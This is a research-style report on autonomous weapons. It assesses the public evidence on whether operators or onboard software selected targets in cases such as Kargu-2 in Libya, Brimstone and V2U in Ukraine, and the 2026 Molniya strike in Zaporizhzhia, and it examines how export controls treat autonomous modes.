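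The advantage shrinks as one person takes on more munitions or has less time for each. Shereshevsky has a related worry about speed. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day, about 180 times the rate. Unless the force adds people in proportion, each target gets less attention. Even if every approval is careful and lawful, the total destruction may be far greater, because armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone for lack of capacity.

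### Latent autonomous modes

If a weapon has a built-in but disabled autonomous mode, the operator's control also depends on what prevents the weapon from using that mode and who can change that restriction.

| What prevents autonomous selection | Who can change it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the munition has no sensor or computer able to find targets | The manufacturer or a workshop, by fitting new parts | Sometimes a missing sensor, rarely a missing computer |
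| Software: the function is absent or locked | Whoever controls the software, usually the manufacturer or the armed force | Nothing |
| Setting: the crew has chosen another mode | The crew, if their orders allow it | Nothing, unless the force releases its records |
| Orders: commanders forbid the mode | The commanders, or the government above them | Nothing, if the orders are secret |

A hardware limit is the hardest to remove quickly, and an order, such as the one against using Brimstone's radar search, is the easiest. A locked function falls in between, because a soldier at the front may be unable to unlock it, but a government at war could ask the manufacturer to unlock it in every munition in stock.

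Israel's Mini Harpy carries both a seeker for radar signals and a camera. According to a description that Watts and Bode cite, it can attack a transmitting radar fully autonomously or, under an operator's guidance, attack a target that is not transmitting. Someone who photographed one in flight or collected the wreckage would find the same two sensors in either case, so the airframe reveals little about whether an operator controlled the attack. In the early 2000s, the maker of the original Harpy developed a data link for it so that a person could designate targets remotely. A Harpy with that link might therefore not be operating autonomously.

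Switchblade is harder to classify. Its makers advertise recognition software for the smaller model and say that an operator must approve each strike. An AeroVironment official has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". This could mean that engineers have the parts and could combine them, or that the function is nearly finished. The remark does not establish that any Switchblade in service has an autonomous mode.

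Britain had ordered the smaller Switchblade by April 2023, while its air-power doctrine stated that the country had no armed autonomous aircraft systems and no intention of developing them. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords inquiry, Watts asked the government to clarify that statement. The order and the statement are compatible if an operator approves every strike, but Watts points out that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role from public sources. This also makes accusations hard to prove, because the presence of recognition software in a munition does not show that anyone let it choose a target.

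Governments could disclose more without publishing their software. Watts suggests using an American presentation to the CCW experts as a model. The presentation covered C-RAM, a gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, and explained which functions were automated and what the crew did. Bode and Watts also want states to publish details of how they train operators, which would help show whether operators learn to question the system's suggestions or merely to approve them.

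A software update could make a presentation's description of a weapon out of date. To establish who selected the target in a particular attack, an investigator would need the munition's settings at launch, the picture the operator saw and the time between the suggestion of a target and the operator's approval. Armed forces could keep these records even if they released them only to a court or a parliamentary committee.

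## Which modes have been used in combat?

No armed force seems to have released records showing which mode was used in any attack where a munition may have chosen its own target. Outsiders have to infer the mode from official statements, wreckage, video and advertising. Most of this evidence shows what a munition could do rather than what it did on a particular flight.

### What each kind of evidence can show

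Official statements are most useful when officials describe their own side's weapons in detail, but they rarely do. Britain's account of the Sebha salvo mentioned radar guidance but not the attack mode. Most public information about Russian drones comes from Ukrainian officials, who can examine the wreckage but may be biased because their country is at war with Russia.

Investigators can identify a munition and its parts from wreckage. In Ukraine they often find a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia designed for robots and machine vision. The same computer can compare the ground with a stored map, hold a target lock or choose a target, so finding one does not show which mode the munition used. Recovered software is better evidence. If it lists the kinds of object that the developers trained a drone to attack, they probably meant the drone to select targets. Only a flight log would show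 which object the software accepted as a target.

A missing antenna rules out radio control, but it does not prove that a drone chose its own target. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that a drone without one may be flying to preset coordinates on a conventional autopilot. It may also be controlled through an optical fibre. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a fibre-guided version of Molniya, a cheap plywood strike drone. Investigators have to exclude both possibilities before concluding that the drone selected the target itself. The presence of an antenna does not prove that a person selected the target either, because the crew may not have used the radio link.

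Video from a munition's camera shows that it was sending images to someone, and its flight path may hint at whether a person or software was steering. The Russian company ZALA Aero said that its Lancet loitering munition had hit a Magura V7, a Ukrainian naval drone. Because the Magura is fast, the hit might suggest that software steered the final approach. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and thought the manoeuvres looked like an operator's. Their judgement is useful, but they made it by eye. Even proof that software had steered the munition would not show that software had selected the boat as its target.

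Sales claims are the weakest evidence. When KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition made by Kalashnikov, appeared in Ukraine in 2022, some reports suggested that it might be choosing targets with AI. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* found this doubtful, because nobody had produced evidence of such an upgrade and Kalashnikov, which was boasting about the weapon's use in Ukraine, would very likely have advertised one. Manufacturers also use "autonomous" loosely. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the developers of Tyuvik, another Russian drone, describe it as striking targets autonomously after an operator has determined the target, which is a semi-autonomous attack.

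### Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors sanctions on the country, described an offensive that forces allied with the UN-recognised government had begun a year earlier against General Khalifa Haftar's troops (the passage appears in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, attacked supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel said crews had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

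The panel did not identify the weapon used in any particular attack. Its use of the word "or" means that remotely piloted drones could have struck every convoy it had in mind. The passage gives no date or place for an attack by a Kargu-2, and no explanation of how the panel knew what settings the crews had used. Photographs of wreckage support the panel's finding that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but they cannot show which mode was used.

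A munition can attack without a data link even if it does not select its own target. A Kargu-2 that had locked on to a lorry chosen by the operator, for example, could complete its attack without the link. The panel's use of the word "find" and the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" suggests that it meant the munition could also select targets, but both describe what the munition could do and do not establish that this capability was used.

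Newspapers went further than the panel. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that drones might have attacked people "without being instructed to", although somebody must have launched the munitions and set them up. Both the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) and the American broadcaster GPB noted at the time that the panel never stated that an autonomous attack had killed anyone.

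Kargu's manufacturer, STM, has made conflicting statements about whether the drone can attack autonomously. The Independent cites STM's description of Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects so that it can select and engage targets. GPB reports that it can operate either autonomously or manually. After the panel's report caused an outcry, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to stress autonomy before the report and a reason to play it down afterwards, a pattern that Bode and Watts warned about. Its advertising suggests that an autonomous attack was possible, and its later denial is only weak evidence against one. There may have been an autonomous attack in Libya in 2020, but the public record doesn't establish it.

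### Harop and Harpy in the Caucasus and South Asia

The evidence on Harop is better, partly because its radar-homing seeker could not have found one of its reported targets. In April 2016 Armenian officials said that an Azerbaijani Harop had struck a bus taking volunteers to the front in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven. A bus does not emit the air-defence radar signals that the seeker follows. Harop's maker says an operator uses the munition's cameras to find other targets, so a person most likely selected the bus.

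Azerbaijan used Harop again in the war of autumn 2020, and its defence ministry published video that loitering munitions had recorded as they dived. The reasoning about the bus also applies to any strike on a lorry, gun or trench, but the mode is harder to judge if the target was a working radar. If Harop has the radar-homing mode that some sources describe, it could have found the transmitter by itself while its camera sent back much the same pictures. Some accounts of the war also name Harpy, but they offer little evidence, and writers easily confuse the two munitions because they have similar names and the same maker.

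India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 8 May the Indian government said its forces had attacked air-defence radars and other systems at several places in Pakistan and put one at Lahore out of action. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, and it showed wreckage. Some Indian press reports also named Harpy.

The wreckage is good evidence that India used Harop, but almost no evidence of which mode it used. Harpy selects air-defence radars for itself, but a Harop operator can also attack them by eye, and a munition that Pakistan shot down had not yet attacked anything. If India fired Harpies at the Lahore site, those attacks were autonomous unless the munitions had been fitted with a data link, because Harpy has no other way to find a target. Neither government has proved that the munitions were Harpies.

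Harpy is the standard example of a munition that chooses its own targets, and several countries have owned it for decades, yet there seems to be no well-documented case of its use in a combat attack. Supporters can cite its long service as evidence that armed forces accept such weapons, but without a documented combat record they can't show that it attacks the right radars in war.

### Brimstone in Ukraine

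British ministers said in April 2022 that they would send Ukraine ground-launched Brimstone missiles, and by May, video from Ukraine showed crews launching them from a truck. In November the Ministry of Defence said it had also supplied Brimstone 2. Most writers believe the first deliveries were first-generation missiles from British stocks, though the record is less clear on this.

Justin Bronk says the first variant flies to an assigned area and searches it for armoured vehicles, which matches the indirect attack described in Mulholland's 2006 briefing. Bronk's account establishes what the missile can do, but we can only infer how Ukrainian crews used it.

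The launcher helps indicate which mode was used. A Tornado pilot could pick out a tank with the aircraft's sight before releasing the missile, but the crew of a truck parked kilometres behind the front has no comparable view. If the missile had only its radar seeker, the crew would have had to give it a position and search limits and let it find a vehicle there. The missile would have selected which vehicle to hit if there were several inside those limits. But if there was only a single tank, watched by a reconnaissance drone, the crew would in effect have chosen the target, and the attack would have been semi-autonomous.

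The dual-mode missile and Brimstone 2 both have laser seekers, so another possible explanation is that a soldier or a drone near the target marked it with a laser.

If the first batch of Brimstones really had no laser, Ukrainian crews probably fired at least some of them in autonomous mode. Neither government has published the settings for any launch. In autonomous mode, crews would have had to keep their search areas clear of their own tanks, many of which were the same Soviet models that the Russians were driving.

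### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published details of Russia's V2U loitering munition on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) summarises them. V2U carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who has examined recovered examples and now advises the government.

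HUR said that V2U could search for and select targets by itself. But the version it described also had a mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card that let an operator watch the camera feed and fly the drone manually. Anyone who recovered that version could not have told which mode the crew had used.

Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile network, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. The later V2Us still had the Jetson Orin, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in images. From this she concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The change strengthens her case, because Russian engineers removed a link that they had earlier thought worth installing.

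V2Us without modems likely chose their own targets, but they could instead have flown to a building that a person had chosen, because V2U can navigate by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. DroneXL reports that on some test flights a person picked the objective and the software handled only the last part of the flight. Russia has apparently used V2U in more than one mode, so knowing that an attack used a V2U is not enough to tell which mode it used.

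The available evidence does not show whether the best-known V2U attack was autonomous. By Beskrestnov's account, seven of the drones flew over Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, in May 2025. They seemed to detect vehicles outside a parcel office and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. Each had different colours on its wings, which he thought helped the drones to recognise one another. Bondar says that the drones selected their targets autonomously and decided as a group. However, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so several operators could have seen the same vehicles and steered the drones towards them. Beskrestnov was interpreting the drones' behaviour without any published onboard records.

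Long War Journal is more cautious. It suggests that, if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the developers may have programmed it to accept civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. The drones' reported behaviour fits both explanations. The first would be a recognition error. In the second case, the software would have worked as intended, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the target profile.

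Beskrestnov described the method more clearly in September 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). An operator can give such a drone a picture of a warehouse and tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it detects. This is the simplest form of autonomous attack, since the drone selects the particular building after the operator has chosen a direction and a type of building. Gwara Media also reports that AI-driven V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, but does not say whether people had chosen the particular stations.

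### Ukraine's own tests

Ukrainian forces are testing similar weapons in Crimea, with AI systems that select targets independently, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said. His statement appears in *NYT* (2026), in which the independent Russian outlet Meduza summarises reporting by The New York Times. It deserves more weight than an accusation against an enemy because Fedorov was describing his own country's weapons, and the admission could embarrass a government that stresses its respect for the law of war. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. The type of drone, the target profiles and any means of stopping an attack remain unclear.

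Zhluktenko, the analyst from Ukraine's 413th regiment, said this year that every system on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable extent. His statement is compatible with Fedorov's if he was talking about weapons in regular use and Fedorov was talking about trials.

An older claim is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut and says the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. It reports two Russian soldiers killed, with the caveat "if true".

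AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers test* reports a claim that autonomous quadcopters killed soldiers in a test near Bakhmut. Nobody seems to have seen this happen. The team concluded that the quadcopters were responsible after piloted drones later surveyed the area and found "a couple" of bodies, but shells, mines or ordinary drones could have killed the same men. Kokhanovskyy also supplies drone technology, and his remark that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" sounds like a sales pitch. A test may well have taken place, but it is unproven that the quadcopters killed anyone. A Ukrainian commander told the same magazine that his unit uses only tools that let a person choose the target and start the attack.

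If the instructions were as broad as Small Wars Journal reports, the crew set almost no limit except the location. The target profile would not have protected a wounded soldier or a farmer in that area. This use differs much more from the Sebha salvo than firing a Brimstone at a Russian tank company would.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The regional administration first said that a drone had hit the station's grounds, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) ("Russians strike Zaporizhzhia"). A third person died later. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman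 Karpii, 48.

Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators believed operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and its onboard software had then chosen what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that experts believe Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

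The investigators began with the absence of a radio link, which Molniya normally has. Mass-produced versions also have a simple target lock. Bondar says it follows a contrasting, moving object that the operator has marked, but doesn't recognise types of vehicle. The drones the investigators examined after this and other attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas. The fatal drone had been flying with about five others, and none of them was transmitting. Together these observations make radio control very unlikely, but they don't exclude preset coordinates.

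Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the Molniya wreckage. A Molniya flying to preset coordinates could use one to match camera images with stored terrain when satellite navigation is jammed, and the investigators found terrain images in the computer's memory. DroneXL argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson Orin, but it also describes the V2U using the same computer for this kind of navigation.

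The investigators' case for onboard selection therefore depends mostly on the code. The computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say experts could read which kinds of object the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. A drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need that training. In the investigators' account, the drone used the terrain images to reach the station and the trained software to pick an object there.

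Outside evidence supports parts of this account. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both were Jetson Orins. Three days before the fatal attack, Beskrestnov had reported a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna. Until then this combination had appeared only on the V2U, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukrainian crews later shot down a similar drone over the city, an interception reported on 9 July.

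Other parts rest only on statements by Ukrainian officials. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Nobody has published the code, or a log showing that the software had accepted a propane tank as a target before the crash. The code proves only what the developers had prepared the drone to do, although DroneXL calls it proof of what the hardware was doing. Beskrestnov says that the drone shot down in July had a circuit meant to blow it up when someone opened its cover, so further evidence may be hard to collect.

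The investigators' interpretation is probably right. It explains the silence, the computer and the code better than the alternatives, and similar drones continued to arrive. Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested autonomous drones on the city since May, concentrating on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. Regina Kharchenko, the acting mayor, counted 54 drone strikes on petrol stations there in the 24 days to 27 July. She did not say how many of those drones chose their own aim point.

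### The crash and the choice of target

The investigators think that the drone failed to fly around an apartment building, struck the wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there. It did not hit a propane tank. If they are right, the software did not select the people the drone killed. It probably did not misclassify them, and may never have detected them.

The three people died because the drone flew into a wall. A drone with an ordinary target lock, or one flying to preset coordinates, could have done the same. Better obstacle avoidance might have saved them, but better recognition of propane tanks would not have. If the drone had flown perfectly, though, it would have exploded among the tanks of a petrol station in a city, which could have killed more people. The strike is therefore poor evidence of how accurately the software recognises targets, but much better evidence of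 what its users were prepared to attack.

An operator watching the video might have steered away from the building or called off the attack on seeing people beside it. Without a link, no one could do either. The same would have been true if Russia had sent an older drone to fixed coordinates, so removing the operator matters here whether or not the software chose anything.

How much the software chose is also debatable. War on the Rocks described a drone with no human involvement, but according to the investigators, people picked the petrol station and the software then chose a tank within it. Brimstone does something similar when it chooses which part of a vehicle to hit. The attack could count as semi-autonomous under the American directive because an operator had selected the station as an individual target. Under the ICRC's definition, it was autonomous if a match with a general profile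 of propane tanks was meant to trigger the strike. The classification would be clearer if investigators knew whether the drone would have attacked another petrol station along the way. If so, the operators had chosen a type of target and a direction rather than an individual station.

Either way, people made the decisions with the gravest consequences when they included propane tanks among the drone's targets and sent it to a petrol station where people were buying fuel. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute calls the weapon a preprogrammed tool that its developers trained in simulation to hunt particular objects. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and nothing published shows that this one was serving the Russians' opponents in a way that would have made it a lawful target.

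According to The Insider, Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. But V2Us had been attacking Ukraine for 17 months by then, and earlier deaths may have gone unrecognised because nobody recovered a readable computer.

In the table below, confidence refers to the judgement about who selected the target. It does not refer to whether the attack took place.

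| Case | Main public evidence | Who probably selected the target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN panel's description, wreckage, conflicting statements by the maker | Unknown; onboard selection is possible | Very low |
| Harop, attack on a bus, 2016 | Armenian officials' account; a bus emits no radar signal | An operator | Fairly high |
| Harop, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Video from munitions | An operator, except perhaps for working radars | Moderate |
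| Harop and possibly Harpy, Pakistan, May 2025 | Statements by both governments, wreckage | Unknown | Very low |
| Brimstone, Ukraine, from 2022 | British statements, video of truck launches, the missile's known design | The missile, in some attacks, if the first batch had no laser | Moderate |
| V2U, Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Beskrestnov's interpretation of the drones' behaviour | Unknown; an operator could have had a link | Low |
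| V2U without a modem, from autumn 2025 | Recovered hardware, reports of its software | The munition, in at least some attacks | Moderate |
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | A drone maker's claim, bodies found later | The munitions, if the test took place as described | Low |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Statement by a former defence minister | The munitions | Moderate |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Missing antennas, radio silence, officials' reading of recovered code | People chose the station; software probably chose the aim point | Moderate to high |

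## Do limits on autonomous modes survive export?

Orders kept RAF crews from using Brimstone's radar search in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those orders don't apply to a country that buys the missile, because its commanders write their own rules of engagement. To preserve the limit after export, the seller has to build it into the missile, make it a condition of sale or persuade the buyer to adopt it.

iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), a working paper by an independent panel of scientists, concludes that a seller cannot guarantee how much control people will exercise when they use the weapon. Governments can still refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. Whether they do so because of an autonomous mode depends partly on what their licensing officials have to examine.

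### What licensing officials have to examine

Officials usually consider what a weapon is, its range and payload, who is buying it and for what purpose. Three international texts guide them.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The regime's 35 members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. CSIS lists Brimstone's payload as 6.3 kilograms and its range as about 25 kilometres, both far below those thresholds. Harpy can fly for hours, so it may come under a less strict category for drones that can travel 300 kilometres with any payload. But that category would also include a drone with the same range whose operator chooses every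 target.

The MTCR guidelines list six factors for officials to weigh, including the buyer's missile programme, the end use and the risk that terrorists will obtain the item. None of the six concerns how the weapon selects its target.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some 40 states coordinate their controls on conventional arms, covers more of these munitions. Its *Munitions List* (2022) includes missiles designed for military use, whatever their range, so it covers Brimstone. The entry for military drones includes "autonomous programmable vehicles" as well as remotely piloted ones, so a drone is listed whether a pilot or a program flies it. The entry does not mention who selects the target. Another entry covers military equipment for detecting, recognising or identifying targets, but does not distinguish a device that shows a tank to a gunner from one that sends a missile towards it.

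Participating states have revised the list since then, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The gap seems to remain. In 2020 iPRAW found that no export-control provision had yet addressed software as a source of autonomous functions. In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote that the long debate about autonomous weapons had still not produced clear norms that translate into export-control obligations.

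The UN *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) comes closest to the issue because it requires governments to consider how a buyer might use the weapon. A party must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for war crimes, such as attacks on civilians. Otherwise it must assess whether the arms could be used to commit a serious violation of the law of war, consider ways to reduce the risk, and refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not mention target selection, but an official could reasonably count an autonomous mode as part of the risk, for instance if the buyer is fighting in towns and the missile can search for pickup trucks.

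In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled, under similar British rules, that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether earlier strikes in Yemen had broken the law of war. The case concerned the buyer's conduct, not the modes of its weapons. Ministers resumed licensing in 2020 after making the assessment. The treaty binds only its parties, and Israel and Turkey, where companies make Harpy, Harop and Kargu, have signed it but not ratified it.

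### Harpy and the dispute over China

Israel sold Harpy to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 the United States tried to stop Israel from upgrading China's Harpys. SIPRI's *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons* estimates that China received about 50 in 1998 and 1999, while the Arms Control Association wrote in 2005 that Israel had sold as many as 100.

Washington had grudgingly accepted the original sale, according to the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief. In 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of spare parts and informed the Americans. Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. By December, American officials believed Israel was going to upgrade them rather than just repair them.

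That month the United States demanded that Israel not return some of the munitions to China, Schiff (2004) reported in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. China already owned them, so Israel risked a crisis with Beijing if it complied. The demand astonished the Israelis who heard it, because Harpy contained no American technology. If that was right, the United States could not rely on its usual rules against passing on American components and had to use its influence over Israel instead.

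The United States had plenty of leverage over Israel. It gave Israel billions of dollars in military aid each year and suspended cooperation on some military programmes. In June 2005 a Pentagon spokesman confirmed American concerns about sales to China without discussing details, according to AFP's *US Raises Concerns About Israeli Military Sales To China* (2005). On 16 August the two defence ministries announced an understanding. Israel's ambassador said its main principle was mutual consultation, and a Pentagon spokesman said the United States would have no veto, according to the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*.

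Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported that Israel would not upgrade the munitions and that Washington had dropped its demand to confiscate them. The Arms Control Association added that Israel would have to compensate China for the cancelled work.

The public reasons concerned China's military strength. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon official who had raised the matter, later said that Washington was "concerned globally about China's military buildup and advanced arms sales to China", according to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*. AFP's *Israel, US Resolve Row Over China Arms Deal* (2005) mentions a fear that American technology in Israeli equipment could be used against Taiwan. That is hard to reconcile with Schiff's report that Harpy contained no American technology. None of these accounts records an objection to Harpy selecting its own targets, and the report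 of the August understanding calls it a surveillance aircraft.

Israel also delivered 100 Harpys to South Korea and about 108 to Turkey in roughly the same period, and Washington seems to have raised no comparable public objection. Like China, these buyers received a weapon that selected its own targets, but China might use it against American forces or Taiwan. Officials may have discussed autonomy in private, but the public evidence suggests that Washington objected because of the military balance.

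The suspected upgrade would still have affected target selection. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it may have included sensors that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off. These sensors could have widened Harpy's narrow target profile or let an operator choose the target, as Harop's cameras do. The reports do not specify which, and the distinction does not seem to have featured in the dispute.

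American pressure stopped Israel from upgrading China's Harpys, but China kept them, along with their autonomous mode, and could still use and study them. It later displayed the ASN-301, a munition so similar that analysts widely describe it as a copy.

### What the sales records contain

The table below lists sales of Harpy and Brimstone. "About" marks figures that SIPRI treats as uncertain.

| Munition | Buyer | Order or licence | Delivery | Number |
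|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | China | About 1998 | 1998–99 | About 50 |
| Harpy | South Korea | 1997 | 1998–2000 | 100 |
| Harpy | India | 1997 | 1999–2000 | About 40 |
| Harpy | Turkey | 1999 | 2001–04 | About 108 |
| Brimstone | Saudi Arabia | Export licence in 2014 | Test missiles by 2015; later deliveries unclear | Not published |
| Brimstone 3 | Germany | July 2024 | Not given | 378 in the first order |
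| Brimstone | Qatar | Unclear | Unclear | Not published |

The register's Harpy figures add up to about 298 munitions for four buyers, but they may be incomplete. The register omits a reported sale of a newer Harpy to Taiwan, which the Jamestown Foundation mentions.

Sources disagree about whether Saudi Arabia has bought Brimstone. Al Defaiya's *Saudi Arabia Buys MBDA Missiles* (2010) cites industry sources who said that the missile was part of an update package for Saudi Tornado aircraft. Britain's Ministry of Defence later told IHS Jane's that the Saudi air force had gained an initial ability to use Brimstone in 2015, after firing a few in tests, but had not yet formally bought it. CSIS nevertheless lists Saudi Arabia as an owner. The 2010 package may have covered preparing the aircraft, with the missiles left to a later contract.

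In an answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for International Trade*, the British department said it held no annual count of weapons exported under the open licences for Saudi Arabia, which covered Brimstone, Storm Shadow cruise missiles and Paveway bombs. An open licence generally sets no limit on quantity. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2019), however, records a single Centurion tank sent to Canada for a collection of historical vehicles.

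Germany's order is much better documented. Its parliament approved a framework for up to 3,266 Brimstone 3 missiles, according to Defence Today's *Germany to equip Eurofighter fleet with Brimstone missiles* (2024). The initial order of 378 costs up to €376 million and includes about 274 missiles for operations, 29 for testing and 75 for training. MBDA will assemble missiles at Schrobenhausen in Bavaria, on the first such line outside Britain, according to Joint Forces News' *MBDA Brimstone 3 for Bundeswehr Eurofighters* (2024). Qatar also uses Brimstone on its Eurofighters, according to Jennings's *Germany buys Brimstone missiles for Eurofighters*.

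SIPRI's 1995–2005 register lists no sales of Harop and ends long before Kargu appeared. Use in combat has since shown that Azerbaijan and India have Harop, and that Kargu-2 reached Libya while the country was under a UN arms embargo. The Libyan case gives little support for relying on recipient controls alone, since the embargo should have kept the weapon out whatever its modes.

No public record of these sales shows what the munitions were set up to do. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* states that each database entry gives the weapon's designation, a short description, the numbers and dates, and any comments. Entries have no field for the software version or the modes available. An entry could describe a Harpy with a data link in the same words as one without. The database also excludes most components, support services and technology transfers, so a later software update that added or removed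 a mode would not appear as a new delivery.

Official reports have similar gaps. The British form lists the trading partner, the number of items and a description. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, states may leave out commercially sensitive information or anything that affects national security. An export record also would not contain the buyer's rules of engagement, which its commanders can change after the missiles arrive.

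### Nvidia modules in Russian drones

Controls on finished munitions matter less to a force that can build its own. Russia's V2U and the Molniya drones used against Zaporizhzhia contained Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Ukrainian investigators have also reported Nvidia modules in Lancet and in a version of the Shahed attack drone. In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price of a developer kit with one of the smaller Orin modules to $249. By comparison, SIPRI estimates that Turkey's Harpy deal was probably worth $76 million, or about $700,000 per munition.

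Nvidia stopped shipping products to Russia in March 2022. It confirmed that the computers in two Molniyas were Jetson Orins, but that does not show who supplied them. Ukraine's military intelligence said that the V2U's module was inside a small computer from the Chinese company Leetop. A module can thus pass through several ordinary civilian sales before somebody sends it to Russia. Western sanctions prohibit that final step, but officials have to find it among many legitimate orders for robots and cameras.

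Export rules for weapons do not fit a general-purpose computer like the Jetson. The Wassenaar list mainly covers items designed or modified for military use. The Arms Trade Treaty covers components only when the exporter sends them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a listed weapon, so it would not normally cover a box of computers for a robotics company.

Software is even harder to control. The V2U reportedly used YOLOv5, a program that anyone can download, and SIPRI explains that export controls generally exempt software in the public domain. "Catch-all" controls can cover unlisted software and technology, but under the common international standard they apply only to uses in weapons of mass destruction or to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. Russia is not under such an embargo and could veto one. Many governments have gone further through sanctions.

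Brockmann suggests looking at the data that developers use to train software, since its labels and structure can reveal what they want the software to do. A collection of labelled images of propane tanks taken from above would reveal more about a drone's intended targets than its processor does. But Russia can photograph and label such objects itself, in which case no export takes place.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on Jetson modules would hinder semi-autonomous drones as much as autonomous ones. That may suit countries trying to weaken Russia's army, but the ban would not regulate whether a person or the drone selects the target.

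### Removing a mode, setting conditions and inspecting

A seller could remove the autonomous mode before delivery. This is the strongest remedy for an advanced missile, because new orders alone would not let the buyer's crews use the mode. It also fits what iPRAW calls "control by design", in which designers restrict what a weapon can do instead of relying only on its users.

Without autonomous target selection, Harpy would be almost useless unless the seller added a data link and a way for an operator to choose targets. With Brimstone, the seller would have to remove or lock the search function in software rather than take out the radar, because the combined laser and radar mode needs it. The buyer might find a way to restore the function, or demand that the seller do so during a war. A government that wants its allies to fight from the same stock of missiles may also be reluctant to give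 them a different version, especially if they assemble the missiles themselves.

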